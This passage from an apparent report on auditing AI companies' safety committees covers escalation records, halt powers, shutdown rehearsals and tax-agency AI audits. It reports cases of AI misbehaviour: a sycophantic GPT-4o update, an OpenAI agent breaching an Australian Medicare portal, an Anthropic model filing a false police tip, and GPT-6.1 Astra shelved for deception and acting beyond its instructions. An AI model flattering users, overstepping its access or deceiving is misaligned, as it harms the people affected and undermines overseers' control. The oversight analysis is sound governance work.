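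OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

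OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. Until then, the evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while newer tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress. The company promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and a bad personality, among other faults, as grounds for blocking one. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to its testers' hands-on checks.

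OpenAI wrote this account about itself within ten days of the launch. It is good evidence that the company made a mistake, because companies seldom invent embarrassing errors. It is much weaker evidence about escalation, because it doesn't identify who decided, when the testers spoke up, or whether the decision-makers read the testers' comments or a summary. The account uses "we" throughout and mentions no committee.

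It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee heard about the testers' unease. Company leaders were supposed to brief the committee on major releases. OpenAI calls its updates to GPT-4o "major" in one passage but calls this one "fairly subtle" in another. An auditor would want to know which description leaders used when deciding whether to brief the committee. If they considered the update subtle, the committee may have learned of the problem from the news.

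An auditor could test the new rules by choosing a later update and reading the testers' notes before looking at the approval. If a tester was uneasy, the approval should respond to that concern. Someone must still judge when a vague impression is serious enough to block a launch, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its account whose job that is. Because a comment like "slightly off" is easy to overrule, it would help if testers had to attach two or three of the conversations that bothered them.

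### Detection and notification in 2026

A company can't escalate a problem it hasn't noticed. Two incidents in 2026 show how long a company can take to notice a problem and then wait before telling those affected. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and in July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

| | Medicare portal, OpenAI | Police tip, Anthropic |
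|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| Company noticed | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | More than two months later |
| Company told the agency | 10 September, at least 29 days after noticing | 7 October, 81 days after the incident |
| Company told an oversight committee | Not public | Not public |

The Australian dates come from emails and messages that the government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. OpenAI's security team found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

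OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 more hours passed before staff found it. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also said internal communication "could have been much better", White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon said OpenAI now reports such incidents immediately.

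Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic discovered it more than two months after the model sent it, according to TechCrunch, as cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). If that is right, at most 19 days passed between the discovery and the call to the police. The police didn't know about the tip until that call because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

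The two delays need different remedies. Anthropic's delay seems to have come mainly from weak monitoring, which a better escalation rule wouldn't have fixed. For at least four weeks of OpenAI's delay, people inside the company knew about the breach but the agency did not.

Neither company appears to have said publicly whether or when it told an oversight committee about its incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does state that the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

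OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, three weeks after its security team had logged the Medicare breach and a week before the company wrote to Services Australia. The breach may have had no bearing on Astra's safety, but a committee with the power to halt the release would surely have wanted to know that one of the company's agents had broken into a government system. An auditor should check whether the committee members' papers mentioned it. It is also unclear whether Sam Altman knew about the breach. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met Altman in September and said Altman did not mention it.

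Auditors can measure such delays across many incidents. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, examined how Services Australia handles its own data breaches. The agency reported 165 breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them (71%) 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An auditor of an AI company could calculate the same figure for its committee by listing the dates when staff noticed each serious incident and when the committee heard about it.

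### Concerns that leave no trace

The main objection to the trace test, which also applies to detailed minutes, is that staff who expect an auditor to read their words may raise awkward concerns only in conversation, or keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons for silence, including fear of retaliation from managers or colleagues and the belief that speaking up won't change anything. Money can matter too. The paper cites an experiment in which groups acted dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggests that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect.

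The objection is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. The research behind it comes from other settings, and nobody seems to have measured how AI developers' staff behave before and after a log review. Homewood and colleagues, however, cite a study suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. If so, a review could uncover some concerns even as it pushes others out of the records.

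Besides private interviews, the paper's remedies include anonymous reporting systems, staff surveys and strong whistleblower protection. Surveys seem especially useful because they can estimate how many concerns never reach the logs. An auditor could ask every tester whether, in the past year, they had a serious concern that they raised only in conversation or not at all. If a fifth of them said yes, the auditor would know that even a tidy set of tickets was incomplete, without learning who those testers were.

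Homewood and colleagues also suggest paying bonuses for compliance and penalising breaches, which looks riskier for escalation. A bonus for each ticket would produce too many tickets, and a penalty for discussing a danger off the record would give engineers a good reason not to mention it again.

The auditor can reduce the problem by reading less. Tickets and timestamps are enough to trace most warnings, so the auditor can request private messages only where those records stop, and can leave testers' names out of the report. The company can let people raise concerns in conversation, and require only that someone log the concern and the answer in a line or two by the next day. With management's consent, the auditor can also file a harmless test warning and time how long it takes to reach the committee, without reading anyone's messages.

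The records still show some signs of missing conversations. The number of tickets may fall sharply after the company announces the audit, or a severe ticket may end with only "discussed offline". In that case, the auditor should separately ask the people involved what they agreed and who made the decision.

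## Evidence that the power has been used, or would work if it were

A timely warning to the committee helps only if the members act on it and management obeys them. The best evidence that both would happen is a past case in which both did. But public accounts of held-back models rarely identify who made the decision, and a committee may have gone years without halting anything. When no such case can be found, the auditor needs other evidence.

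### Five ways to use the power

The table ranks five things a committee can do, starting with the strongest evidence that it has power over management.

| What the committee did | Records that tie the decision to the committee | What would point to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a release | A dated vote, a launch plan still in force that day, and a cancellation message that cites the vote | Management had already cancelled the launch |
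| Withdrew a system in use | The committee's order, followed by server logs of the shutdown | An earlier order from a regulator or the chief executive |
| Delayed a release | A vote that sets what must happen first, and a later vote that ends the delay | The team was already behind schedule |
| Approved with conditions that people enforced | Conditions that were not in the team's application, and proof that the team met them | The team had proposed the conditions itself |
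| Asked for more tests | The request, the new results, and a decision dated after them | The team had already planned the tests |

Refusing a launch is probably stronger evidence of the committee's power than withdrawing a live system. A refusal usually comes while management still hopes to launch, whereas by the time of a withdrawal the harm may be visible and management may want the system gone too. The case for ranking withdrawal first is that it can cost a company more than shelving a new system. Requests for tests rank last because a purely advisory body can make them, but they are much better evidence if the release stayed blocked until the results came back.

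The auditor needs to know what management wanted the day before the committee's decision. Launch calendars, draft press releases and emails to customers are good sources. If the head of product had already dropped the launch when the committee refused it, the refusal doesn't show that the committee can halt a launch, because a committee without that power could have produced the same minutes.

The auditor also has to check that the decision took effect. If Heron's forty customers still had access a week after the fictional committee's refusal, the refusal did not stop the deployment, though it may have blocked the general release. The company later gave Kestrel web access without a new decision, so the auditor can count at most one of the two conditions on Kestrel's approval as enforced.

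### What a clean record means

Suppose a committee has reviewed 20 high-risk releases and halted none. Before looking at the record, the auditor thinks the committee is equally likely to be effective or powerless. An effective committee would halt 2% of the releases it reviews, and a powerless one would halt none.

An effective committee has a 98% chance of letting any one release through, so its chance of letting through all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. For a powerless committee the chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the committee is effective is:

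(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 40%

After 20 reviews without a halt, the auditor's estimated probability that the committee is good has fallen only from 50% to 40%, because even a good committee rarely halts a release. At these rates, it would take 146 reviews without a halt for the probability to fall below 5%. With ten high-risk releases a year, that would take more than 14 years.

Smaller interventions are more informative because a working committee makes them more often. Suppose an effective committee would intervene in some way in 20% of reviews, for instance by adding a condition or asking for another test, while a passive one would do so in 1%. The chance of no interventions in 20 reviews is 0.80²⁰, or about 0.0115, for the effective committee and 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, for the passive one. The chance that the committee is effective is then:

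(0.5 × 0.0115) / (0.5 × 0.0115 + 0.5 × 0.818) ≈ 1.4%

So a committee that has never halted a release may be perfectly sound, but one that has never changed anything almost certainly isn't, if the assumed rates are about right. They matter a great deal:

| What the auditor counts | Rate for an effective committee | Rate for a powerless or passive one | Chance it is effective after none in 20 reviews |
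|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| Halts | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| Halts | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Any intervention | 5% | 1% | 30% |
| Any intervention | 10% | 1% | 13% |
| Any intervention | 20% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Any intervention | 20% | 5% | 3% |

The auditor's initial confidence also matters. At the original rates, an auditor who began 80% confident in the committee would still be 73% confident after 20 reviews without a halt, but only about 5% confident after 20 reviews without any intervention.

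A single intervention doesn't show that the committee is effective. If effective committees intervene in 20% of reviews and passive ones in 1%, and the committee is equally likely to be either before the audit, exactly one intervention in 20 reviews leaves a 26% chance that it is effective, because a passive committee will occasionally ask for something. Two interventions raise the chance to 90%. The result can therefore depend on whether the auditor counts one borderline request as an intervention, which is a good reason to define the term before reading the files.

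These rates are invented, and an auditor should not present them as measurements. To replace the 20% with a rough estimate, the auditor can give the 20 files to outside experts, with the committee's decisions removed, and ask where they would have intervened. If the experts would have intervened in four cases and the committee did so in none, its record looks bad. If they would have approved all 20 without changes, the committee's clean record does not count against it.

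The calculation also treats the reviews as independent. Twenty reviews might cover four versions each of five models, which would give the committee fewer than twenty independent tests. A committee that teams fear may also find few faults, because the teams fix them before applying. The auditor can look for evidence of this in draft applications and messages. If an engineer wrote "they'll never pass this" and the team then spent a week improving its filters, the committee influenced the release without having to meet.

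The two calculations measure slightly different things, since halts are evidence of whether a committee can stop a release, while interventions are mostly evidence of whether it pays attention. A committee could ask sharp questions in every review and still be unable to stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

### Delays and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI companies have held back or withdrawn several models since the start of 2025, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed within days. The table lists five other cases, and no public account of these five credits an oversight committee with the decision.

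| Case | What stopped | Who announced it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | The release, for about three weeks | The chief executive | Not public |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two models in use, for less than three weeks | Anthropic | The US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some training and parts of the release | OpenAI | Not public |
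| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The release of that version | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems | Not public |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The first stage of training, for at least six weeks | The chief executive | Not public |

#### The open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. In July 2025, OpenAI was a week from releasing one when Sam Altman announced on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). A delay was sensible because, in the words Gizmodo quoted, once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

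OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already had authority to delay releases by then, so it could have ordered this delay. Altman could equally have decided alone or accepted his staff's advice. The "we" in his post doesn't identify who made the decision. When O'Brien asked Zico Kolter that autumn whether the committee had ever halted or mitigated a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

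Confidentiality is a fair reason not to discuss a particular model, but a weaker reason to withhold a yearly count of halts, which would reveal little about any product. An auditor with access could settle the matter by checking whether any of the committee's decision records for July 2025 predates Altman's post.

#### The export-control withdrawal

It is clearest who made the decision in the June 2026 case, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The government also decided when the models could return. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government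 standoff*).

If Anthropic counted this as a use of its internal power to halt, an auditor should reject the claim, but the case is still useful evidence that the company has the technical means to halt a deployment. The order came on Friday 12 June, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 the next morning that the models were off. Few companies have shown so publicly that they can withdraw their best products within a day.

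#### The two Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Executives can act that fast more easily than a part-time committee can, though committee members might have joined a call that evening. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. The delay was therefore probably the company's own decision rather than a response to a government order.

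Astra's launch in September resembles an approval with conditions. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to exceed its authority. An auditor can check these limits in the access logs for launch day. To find out whether the committee imposed them, the auditor would compare the team's application with the decision record. If the application already contained both limits, the committee may only have agreed to them.

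GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of refusal among the five. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

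A company doesn't usually cancel a finished product just before its own event for show, so this is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release, but weak evidence about the committee's power. Under OpenAI's framework the chief executive makes the go/no-go decision, and the public facts fit a chief executive who took his safety staff's advice. In that case, the result would have been the same even if the committee had no power. The auditor should look for a case where Altman or the product team still wanted to launch and the committee did not.

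OpenAI also planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the refusal could be more like a delay. The auditor should check that the next version went back to the committee with new results on deception.

Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that no private company should make it, because each has strong financial reasons to release its models. He wants governments to assess models and decide. That is a reasonable policy position, but if regulators made all the hard decisions, halts would no longer be evidence about a company's committee, as in the Commerce Department's case.

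#### Anthropic's training delay

News reports differed on what Anthropic stopped in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described a delay in training. A passage from the chief executive's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), supports the second account. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January.

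Before asking who decided to delay pretraining, an auditor has to establish whether the committee's charter covers it. If the charter covers only deployments, the delay would not be a use of the committee's power to halt, even if the committee requested it. Dario Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on a higher standard of safety, without identifying who took part. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. The record of who approves the restart may be more useful than the announcement.

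Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that promise in February 2026. The November delay therefore looks like a voluntary choice by management. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong with a model. Except for the Commerce Department's order, the cases are evidence that developers were willing to hold models back, whereas a committee with the power to halt deployments could require them to.

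### Testing a power that nobody has used

An auditor can test a committee's power to halt deployments without waiting for a real emergency. The auditor can check who controls the switches that stop a deployment, ask the company to rehearse a halt, and time the rehearsal.

#### Who holds the permissions

The auditor starts with a list of every account that can launch, stop or restart a model. Committee members rarely need such accounts, and giving them the ability to shut down a company's servers would create a new risk. But someone outside the product team should have one, with written instructions to carry out the committee's orders, so that the committee doesn't depend on the people it is overruling.

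Next, the auditor asks an engineer to launch a harmless test build that the committee has not approved. A working release gate blocks the launch. If the build goes through, the gate serves only as a reminder to get approval. The auditor should also find out who can enter the approval in the system, because a gate that opens when a product manager ticks "committee approved" prevents little more than launches where someone forgot to get approval.

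Most release systems have an emergency bypass, which engineers need when a fault is hurting users. The auditor reads the bypass log and checks whether any high-risk release used it. Controls on internal use need the same test. OpenAI reports that it requires a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use Astra-class models internally, and an auditor could request access to a test model that has not passed one to see whether the request is refused.

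Restarting a model deserves as much attention as stopping it. If the committee halts a model on Friday and an engineer can switch it back on that night without anyone's approval, the committee can't keep the model off.

#### A rehearsed halt

In a rehearsal, the chair issues a real order and staff carry it out on a system that can be stopped without harm. Discussing the steps around a table takes fewer resources and will catch some mistakes, such as an out-of-date phone list, but it won't show whether the shutdown command still works.

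Suppose the fictional company sets up a copy of Kestrel that serves only test accounts, some of them on a partner's servers. The chair then orders a suspension without telling the engineers when it will come.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The chair sends the order |
| 10:06 | The engineer on call reads it |
| 10:10 | The engineer asks the head of product whether to comply |
| 10:55 | The head of product agrees |
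| 11:05 | The company's own servers stop answering |
| 13:20 | The partner's servers stop answering |

The full shutdown took three hours and 20 minutes. The company's own servers shut down within ten minutes of the engineer acting, so the technology there is mostly fine. The partner took two extra hours, and fixing that probably requires a change to the contract.

The 45 minutes spent waiting for the head of product are the worst finding, though not the longest delay. The engineer believed that the committee's order needed management's consent. The head of product agreed in the rehearsal but might have refused in a real dispute. An auditor who recorded only the total time would have missed this problem.

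#### How fast is fast enough

The acceptable time to halt a system depends on how dangerous it is. Three hours may be tolerable for a tool that sorts invoices badly, but an agent attacking another company's network can do a lot of damage in that time. The company should set a limit for each kind of system before the rehearsal, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

OpenAI's rules for its internal runs offer a benchmark for response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour could pass before anyone starts to stop the activity. An auditor could compare that hour with the timestamps of real alerts, then add the time the pause itself took.

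Shutdown tests can't help with an open-weight model, so the auditor should focus entirely on the release gate and confirm that nobody can upload the weights without the committee's approval.

#### What a rehearsal leaves out

A successful rehearsal shows that a halt order can reach the engineers and that the system can be stopped, but it is weak evidence that staff would obey in a bitter dispute. Everyone in a rehearsal knows that the halt is harmless. The chief executive doesn't call the engineer to object, and no customers are threatening to leave.

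The auditor can narrow this gap a little, for example by arranging for the head of product to tell the engineer to wait and then checking whether the engineer follows the written instructions. The engineer may guess that this is part of the exercise, but the test would still show whether the instructions cover a conflict between the committee and management, and many probably don't.

Rehearsals also go out of date. A new cloud partner or a reorganised security team can break a procedure that worked when it was last tested, so a company should rehearse again after such changes and before any especially risky launch.

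### Whether counting halts rewards needless ones

If auditors treat halts as evidence of power, committees have a reason to halt deployments needlessly. Members who want to look independent could refuse a harmless update shortly before the audit. Management could help them by submitting a project it already meant to drop for the committee to refuse. Because of needless halts, hospital patients may wait longer for a better diagnostic tool, and engineers who see good work blocked for show will stop taking the committee seriously.

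A halt can also be good publicity. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra to stir up interest. He answers that many people in AI sincerely fear the technology, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, ABC News reported. They may have risen for other reasons, but an auditor shouldn't assume that holding back a model always hurts the people who run the company.

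Auditors should judge whether each decision fitted the evidence the members had, and should never set a target for halts. The outside experts who reread the 20 files can judge both refusals and approvals. A refusal that none of them would have supported counts against the committee, as does an approval that all of them would have refused. Auditors should also check what happened after each halt. If the committee held a model for three weeks and then approved the same build on the same test results, the auditor should ask what the delay was for.

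This approach has its own problems. Experts disagree, and hindsight may influence them even when the committee's decisions are hidden, because they have probably heard how the release went. A committee can also be right to stop a model that later proves harmless. The auditor should therefore criticise only halts that were clearly unreasonable given what was known at the time.

The technical tests further reduce a committee's temptation to block a good product just to prove that it can. A committee that has never halted a deployment can instead cite a release gate that blocked an unapproved build and a rehearsal that stopped a model on time.

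## What published audits of public agencies found

Three published audits examined how tax agencies govern their AI. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported on the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) in February 2025. In the United States, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in November 2024, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on it in March 2026. The auditors found missing assessments, incomplete lists of systems and unclear responsibilities. None of the auditors reported testing whether a committee could stop a system, although the IRS had a board with formal power to do so for part of the period.

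Most of the systems select tax returns for checking, help staff or answer taxpayers' questions. The main dangers are unfair treatment and loss of privacy. These are less dramatic than the harm a model that writes attack code could do, but they can affect millions of people.

### How ANAO audited the Australian Taxation Office

ANAO examined whether the ATO had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. Its three criteria covered governance; the design, development and deployment of models; and monitoring and reporting. The auditors read emails and other records, met officials and outside stakeholders, walked through systems and considered contributions from citizens. Ten people worked on the audit, which cost about A$893,000.

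In May 2024 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had 43 models of its own in production. The Australian National Audit Office examined the 14 that the ATO had deployed since July 2023, along with a group of models for checking claims for work-related expenses. Examining every model deployed in a period avoids the risk that a random sample would miss the worst one. However, ten of the 14 belonged to one project that assesses tax agents, so a finding about "71% of models" may describe only one team's practices.

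ANAO also depended on the ATO for the list, and the ATO had no central inventory of its AI. In September 2024 the ATO told ANAO it had already disclosed all its uses of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. In January 2025 it told ANAO it was using commercial software with AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data. An auditor testing the list for completeness would have searched purchase records for such software instead of relying on the ATO's answer.

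ANAO judged the ATO's arrangements "partly effective" on all three criteria. It made seven recommendations, and the ATO agreed to all of them.

### The missing ethics assessments

The ATO's rules require staff to assess the ethical risks of new or significantly changed uses of data, including AI. The audit found that in August 2024, 32 of the 43 models in production (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment. These missing assessments did not necessarily all break the rules, because the requirement began only in January 2022 and many of the models are older.

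| Models in production | Total | Without an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced since January 2022 | 22 | 12 |
| Older, and significantly changed since then according to the ATO | 2 | 2 |
| Older, and not significantly changed according to the ATO | 19 | 18 |
| All models | 43 | 32 |

By the ATO's interpretation, 24 models needed an assessment and 14 of them (58%) lacked one. ANAO doubted that interpretation because the ATO's guidance counts "changes or updates to the data, model or model suite" as significant. The ATO replied that an update matters only if it could create or alter an ethical risk. The number of breaches is between 14 and 32, depending on which interpretation is right. To narrow that range, an auditor would have to review the change history of the 18 disputed models.

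The number of completed assessments also overstates how thoroughly the models were assessed. Ten of the 11 models that had one shared one short questionnaire for deciding whether the project needed a full assessment, and the ATO concluded that it did not.

At least 12 new ATO models went into production without the ethics assessment that the rules required. If the ATO had an ethics check that could block a release, it didn't work. The guidance for smaller projects only suggested that staff complete the assessment before deployment. The ethics team kept a register of assessments but did not check whether every project that needed one had completed it. The missing assessments are evidence of a problem in the release process, but they don't show that any model treated people unfairly.

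### Approvals without much to approve

The Australian National Audit Office found that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had no clearly defined arrangements for approving models as they moved from design to deployment. The ATO said two people normally decided whether a model could go live. The lead data scientist gave technical approval, and a manager from the business area that would use the model accepted it. The ATO described no committee vote at this stage.

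For the 14 recent deployments, the records contained the following evidence.

| What ANAO looked for | Models with it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Business approval before deployment | 14 |
| Signed memo that the model had run successfully | 12 |
| Different people building and deploying the model | 12 |
| Data ethics assessment | 10 |
| User acceptance testing | 0 |
| Technical benchmarks to meet before deployment | 0 |
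| Check for bias and fairness during development | 0 |

The ATO's perfect approval rate is weak evidence that anyone was exercising judgement. With no benchmarks and no user tests, it is hard to see what would have led the manager to refuse a model. An auditor who checked only for approvals would have found no problem.

Some of the paperwork was also unreliable. The 14 models had 33 design documents in total. The ATO could show approval for 18, only eight of which had a sign-off from the business area. Yet officers had signed quality checklists recording all 33 as "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. The ATO said that it finalises these documents on delivery and may record updates elsewhere. That may explain some of the gaps, but an auditor still couldn't treat the checklists as proof of a review.

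The ATO deployed all 14 models as "standard changes", its category for low-risk, predictable and repeatable changes to computer systems. A change advisory board is supposed to approve a template for each kind of standard change, which staff can then reuse without going back to the board. ANAO found no evidence that the board had approved the templates for these models, or that anyone had reviewed them each year as required. This resembles the relabelling problem at AI companies, where a release avoids review because someone has classed it as routine.

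The ATO's record keeping was poor enough to need a separate recommendation. In March 2022, for example, the ATO's internal auditors told its audit committee that they had found gaps in AI governance and had given advice on fixing them. When ANAO asked for the advice, the ATO couldn't find it.

### What the Australian committees did

ANAO read the minutes of four senior committees for the two years to June 2024. The executive and risk committees had each discussed AI five times, and the strategy committee had discussed the agency's AI strategy three times. The topics in ANAO's summary included generative AI, risks to the agency as a whole and government initiatives, but none was a decision on whether a particular model should go live. ANAO noted that the committees had no agreed arrangements for receiving reports on AI, so what they heard depended on who raised the subject.

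Several lower bodies at the ATO had AI in their remit. One was the Data Ethics Review Panel, which the ATO set up in November 2021 to hear ethical problems that staff could not resolve. The panel had still not met by April 2024. The missing assessments suggest that few problems would have reached it, though perhaps none was serious enough. In December 2023 and again in February 2024, the ethics team asked the data scientists for an update on a trial assessment of the work-related expenses models, and received no reply. An auditor could ask why nobody took the lack of a reply to the panel.

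Another body, the Business Automation Governance Committee, was supposed to "fulfil" the AI strategy, but the ATO told ANAO that the committee had no formal role in the strategy.

In September 2024, while the audit was under way, the ATO created a Data and Analytics Governance Committee and had the existing groups report to it. According to ANAO, the committee's role includes making decisions to promote responsible use of data and analytics, and its charter notes that this role will evolve. ANAO's account does not mention any authority to stop a model. The main period under audit ended in June 2024, before the committee began work, so ANAO could assess its design at most. ANAO listed the committee among the improvements it observed during the audit, but said it was unclear whether the audit had prompted the change. Other auditors are likely to have the same difficulty identifying why a committee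 was created, because an organisation that knows an audit is coming has a reason to create one.

#### The group that could say no

The ATO had one body with a documented power to approve AI use, but only for public generative AI tools. Staff who want to use one must apply, and a group of senior executives approves or rejects the application. By June 2024 the ATO had approved eight tools, including a version of ChatGPT.

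ANAO described this process and counted the meetings but did not report how many applications the group had refused. It found that the group received no reports on whether staff were following the policy. More than 2,000 staff were using approved tools by December 2024, and the ATO knew of six breaches, all reported by the people who had committed them. Other breaches may have gone undetected, since staff who ignored a refusal and kept quiet about it would not appear in the figures.

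#### What a test would have needed

ANAO did not test whether an ATO committee could stop a system. It would first have had to establish whether any committee had that power. For the generative AI group, it could then have checked network logs against the list of refused tools to see whether staff had used them anyway. It could also have tried to open one on an ATO computer.

The two of its own models that the ATO retired between July 2023 and May 2024 would have been a good place for an auditor to start. The ATO said that its data scientists handle retirements, and gave cost, usefulness and better alternatives as possible reasons. An auditor could have asked who ordered each retirement and whether a committee could have ordered it against the data scientists' wishes. It would also have been worth rehearsing a halt on a copy of one of the 13 models that take some actions automatically, such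 as selecting cases for compliance action.

ANAO said it would focus on governance while it builds the skills for more technical audits. That order is sensible, but for most of these checks auditors need dates, decisions and access logs, not expertise in machine learning.

### How a US board lost its veto

The IRS had the stronger rule. Its *Interim Guidance for New IRM 10.24.1* (May 2024), a set of rules on AI governance, made the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board the "ultimate decision-making body" for approving AI. No system that affected people's safety or rights could go into live use unless a majority of the board voted for it. Officials who authorise computer systems had to wait for that vote, and a support office had to archive how each member voted.

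This power of approval was a power to halt, and the voting archive would have given an auditor very good evidence of its use.

TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), published six months later, set out to assess the IRS's current and planned use of AI. In July 2023 the IRS gave TIGTA a list of 33 AI projects, but TIGTA determined that 16 were not AI. The list it received in February 2024 had 68 projects, 30 of them in use. TIGTA concluded that it could not independently identify the agency's AI inventory, and attributed the inconsistent reporting to changing federal guidance and the agency's efforts to interpret it.

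TIGTA made two recommendations, and the IRS agreed to both. One was to use traffic logs to find staff visits to outside generative AI sites and then block further access, the sort of check that would have helped at the ATO. The other was to speed up work on the new governance structure. TIGTA's summary of its findings reports no test of the board's power to stop a project. Because the structure was still being built, the inspectors would have had little operating history to test, but they could have asked what in its design would technically prevent a project from going live without a vote.

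#### The suspension

The structure that TIGTA wanted to accelerate lasted less than ten months in its original form. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the federal AI policy of the time. On 11 March, IRS's *Interim Policy for AI Governance* (2025) suspended the AI governance roles of the board and the AI Assurance Team, the specialists who checked each project's compliance. The policy stated that "[e]nterprise-level approval for operational use is not currently required" and allowed business units to put AI into use with approval from their own governing body or an authorised official.

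The board returned in February 2026 with a smaller role. Under the current policy (IRS, 2026), an official in the business unit approves each system.

| | May 2024 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a high-risk system for live use | The board, by majority vote | The business unit's own governing body or official | An official in the business unit, after the AI Assurance Team's review |
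| What the board decides about AI | Whether high-risk systems may go live | Nothing | Disputed risk labels, and whether pilots may skip required safeguards |
| Can the board halt a high-risk deployment? | Yes, before live use | No | Only a pilot that would skip safeguards |

A high-risk system ready on 10 March 2025 needed the board's vote, but one ready two days later needed only its own business unit's approval. An auditor who tested that spring's releases against the 2024 policy would have reported breaches that never happened, and one who read only the 2025 policy would not have known that the board once had a veto.

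The suspension also shows why auditors trace a power to its source. The board's veto came from a policy owned by the agency's chief data and analytics officer, and the acting officer removed the veto by memo. The acting officer was responding to presidential orders, so it would be unfair to say that management was evading oversight, but the board had no protection if management had wanted to do so.

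The 2026 policy also provides that if the agency can't properly reduce the risk of a high-impact system, "the IRS must cease the use of the AI". As in memo M-25-21, this duty falls on the agency, not the board. The official responsible for the system's results must also plan its suspension when it performs badly, which is a lot to ask of someone who approved it.

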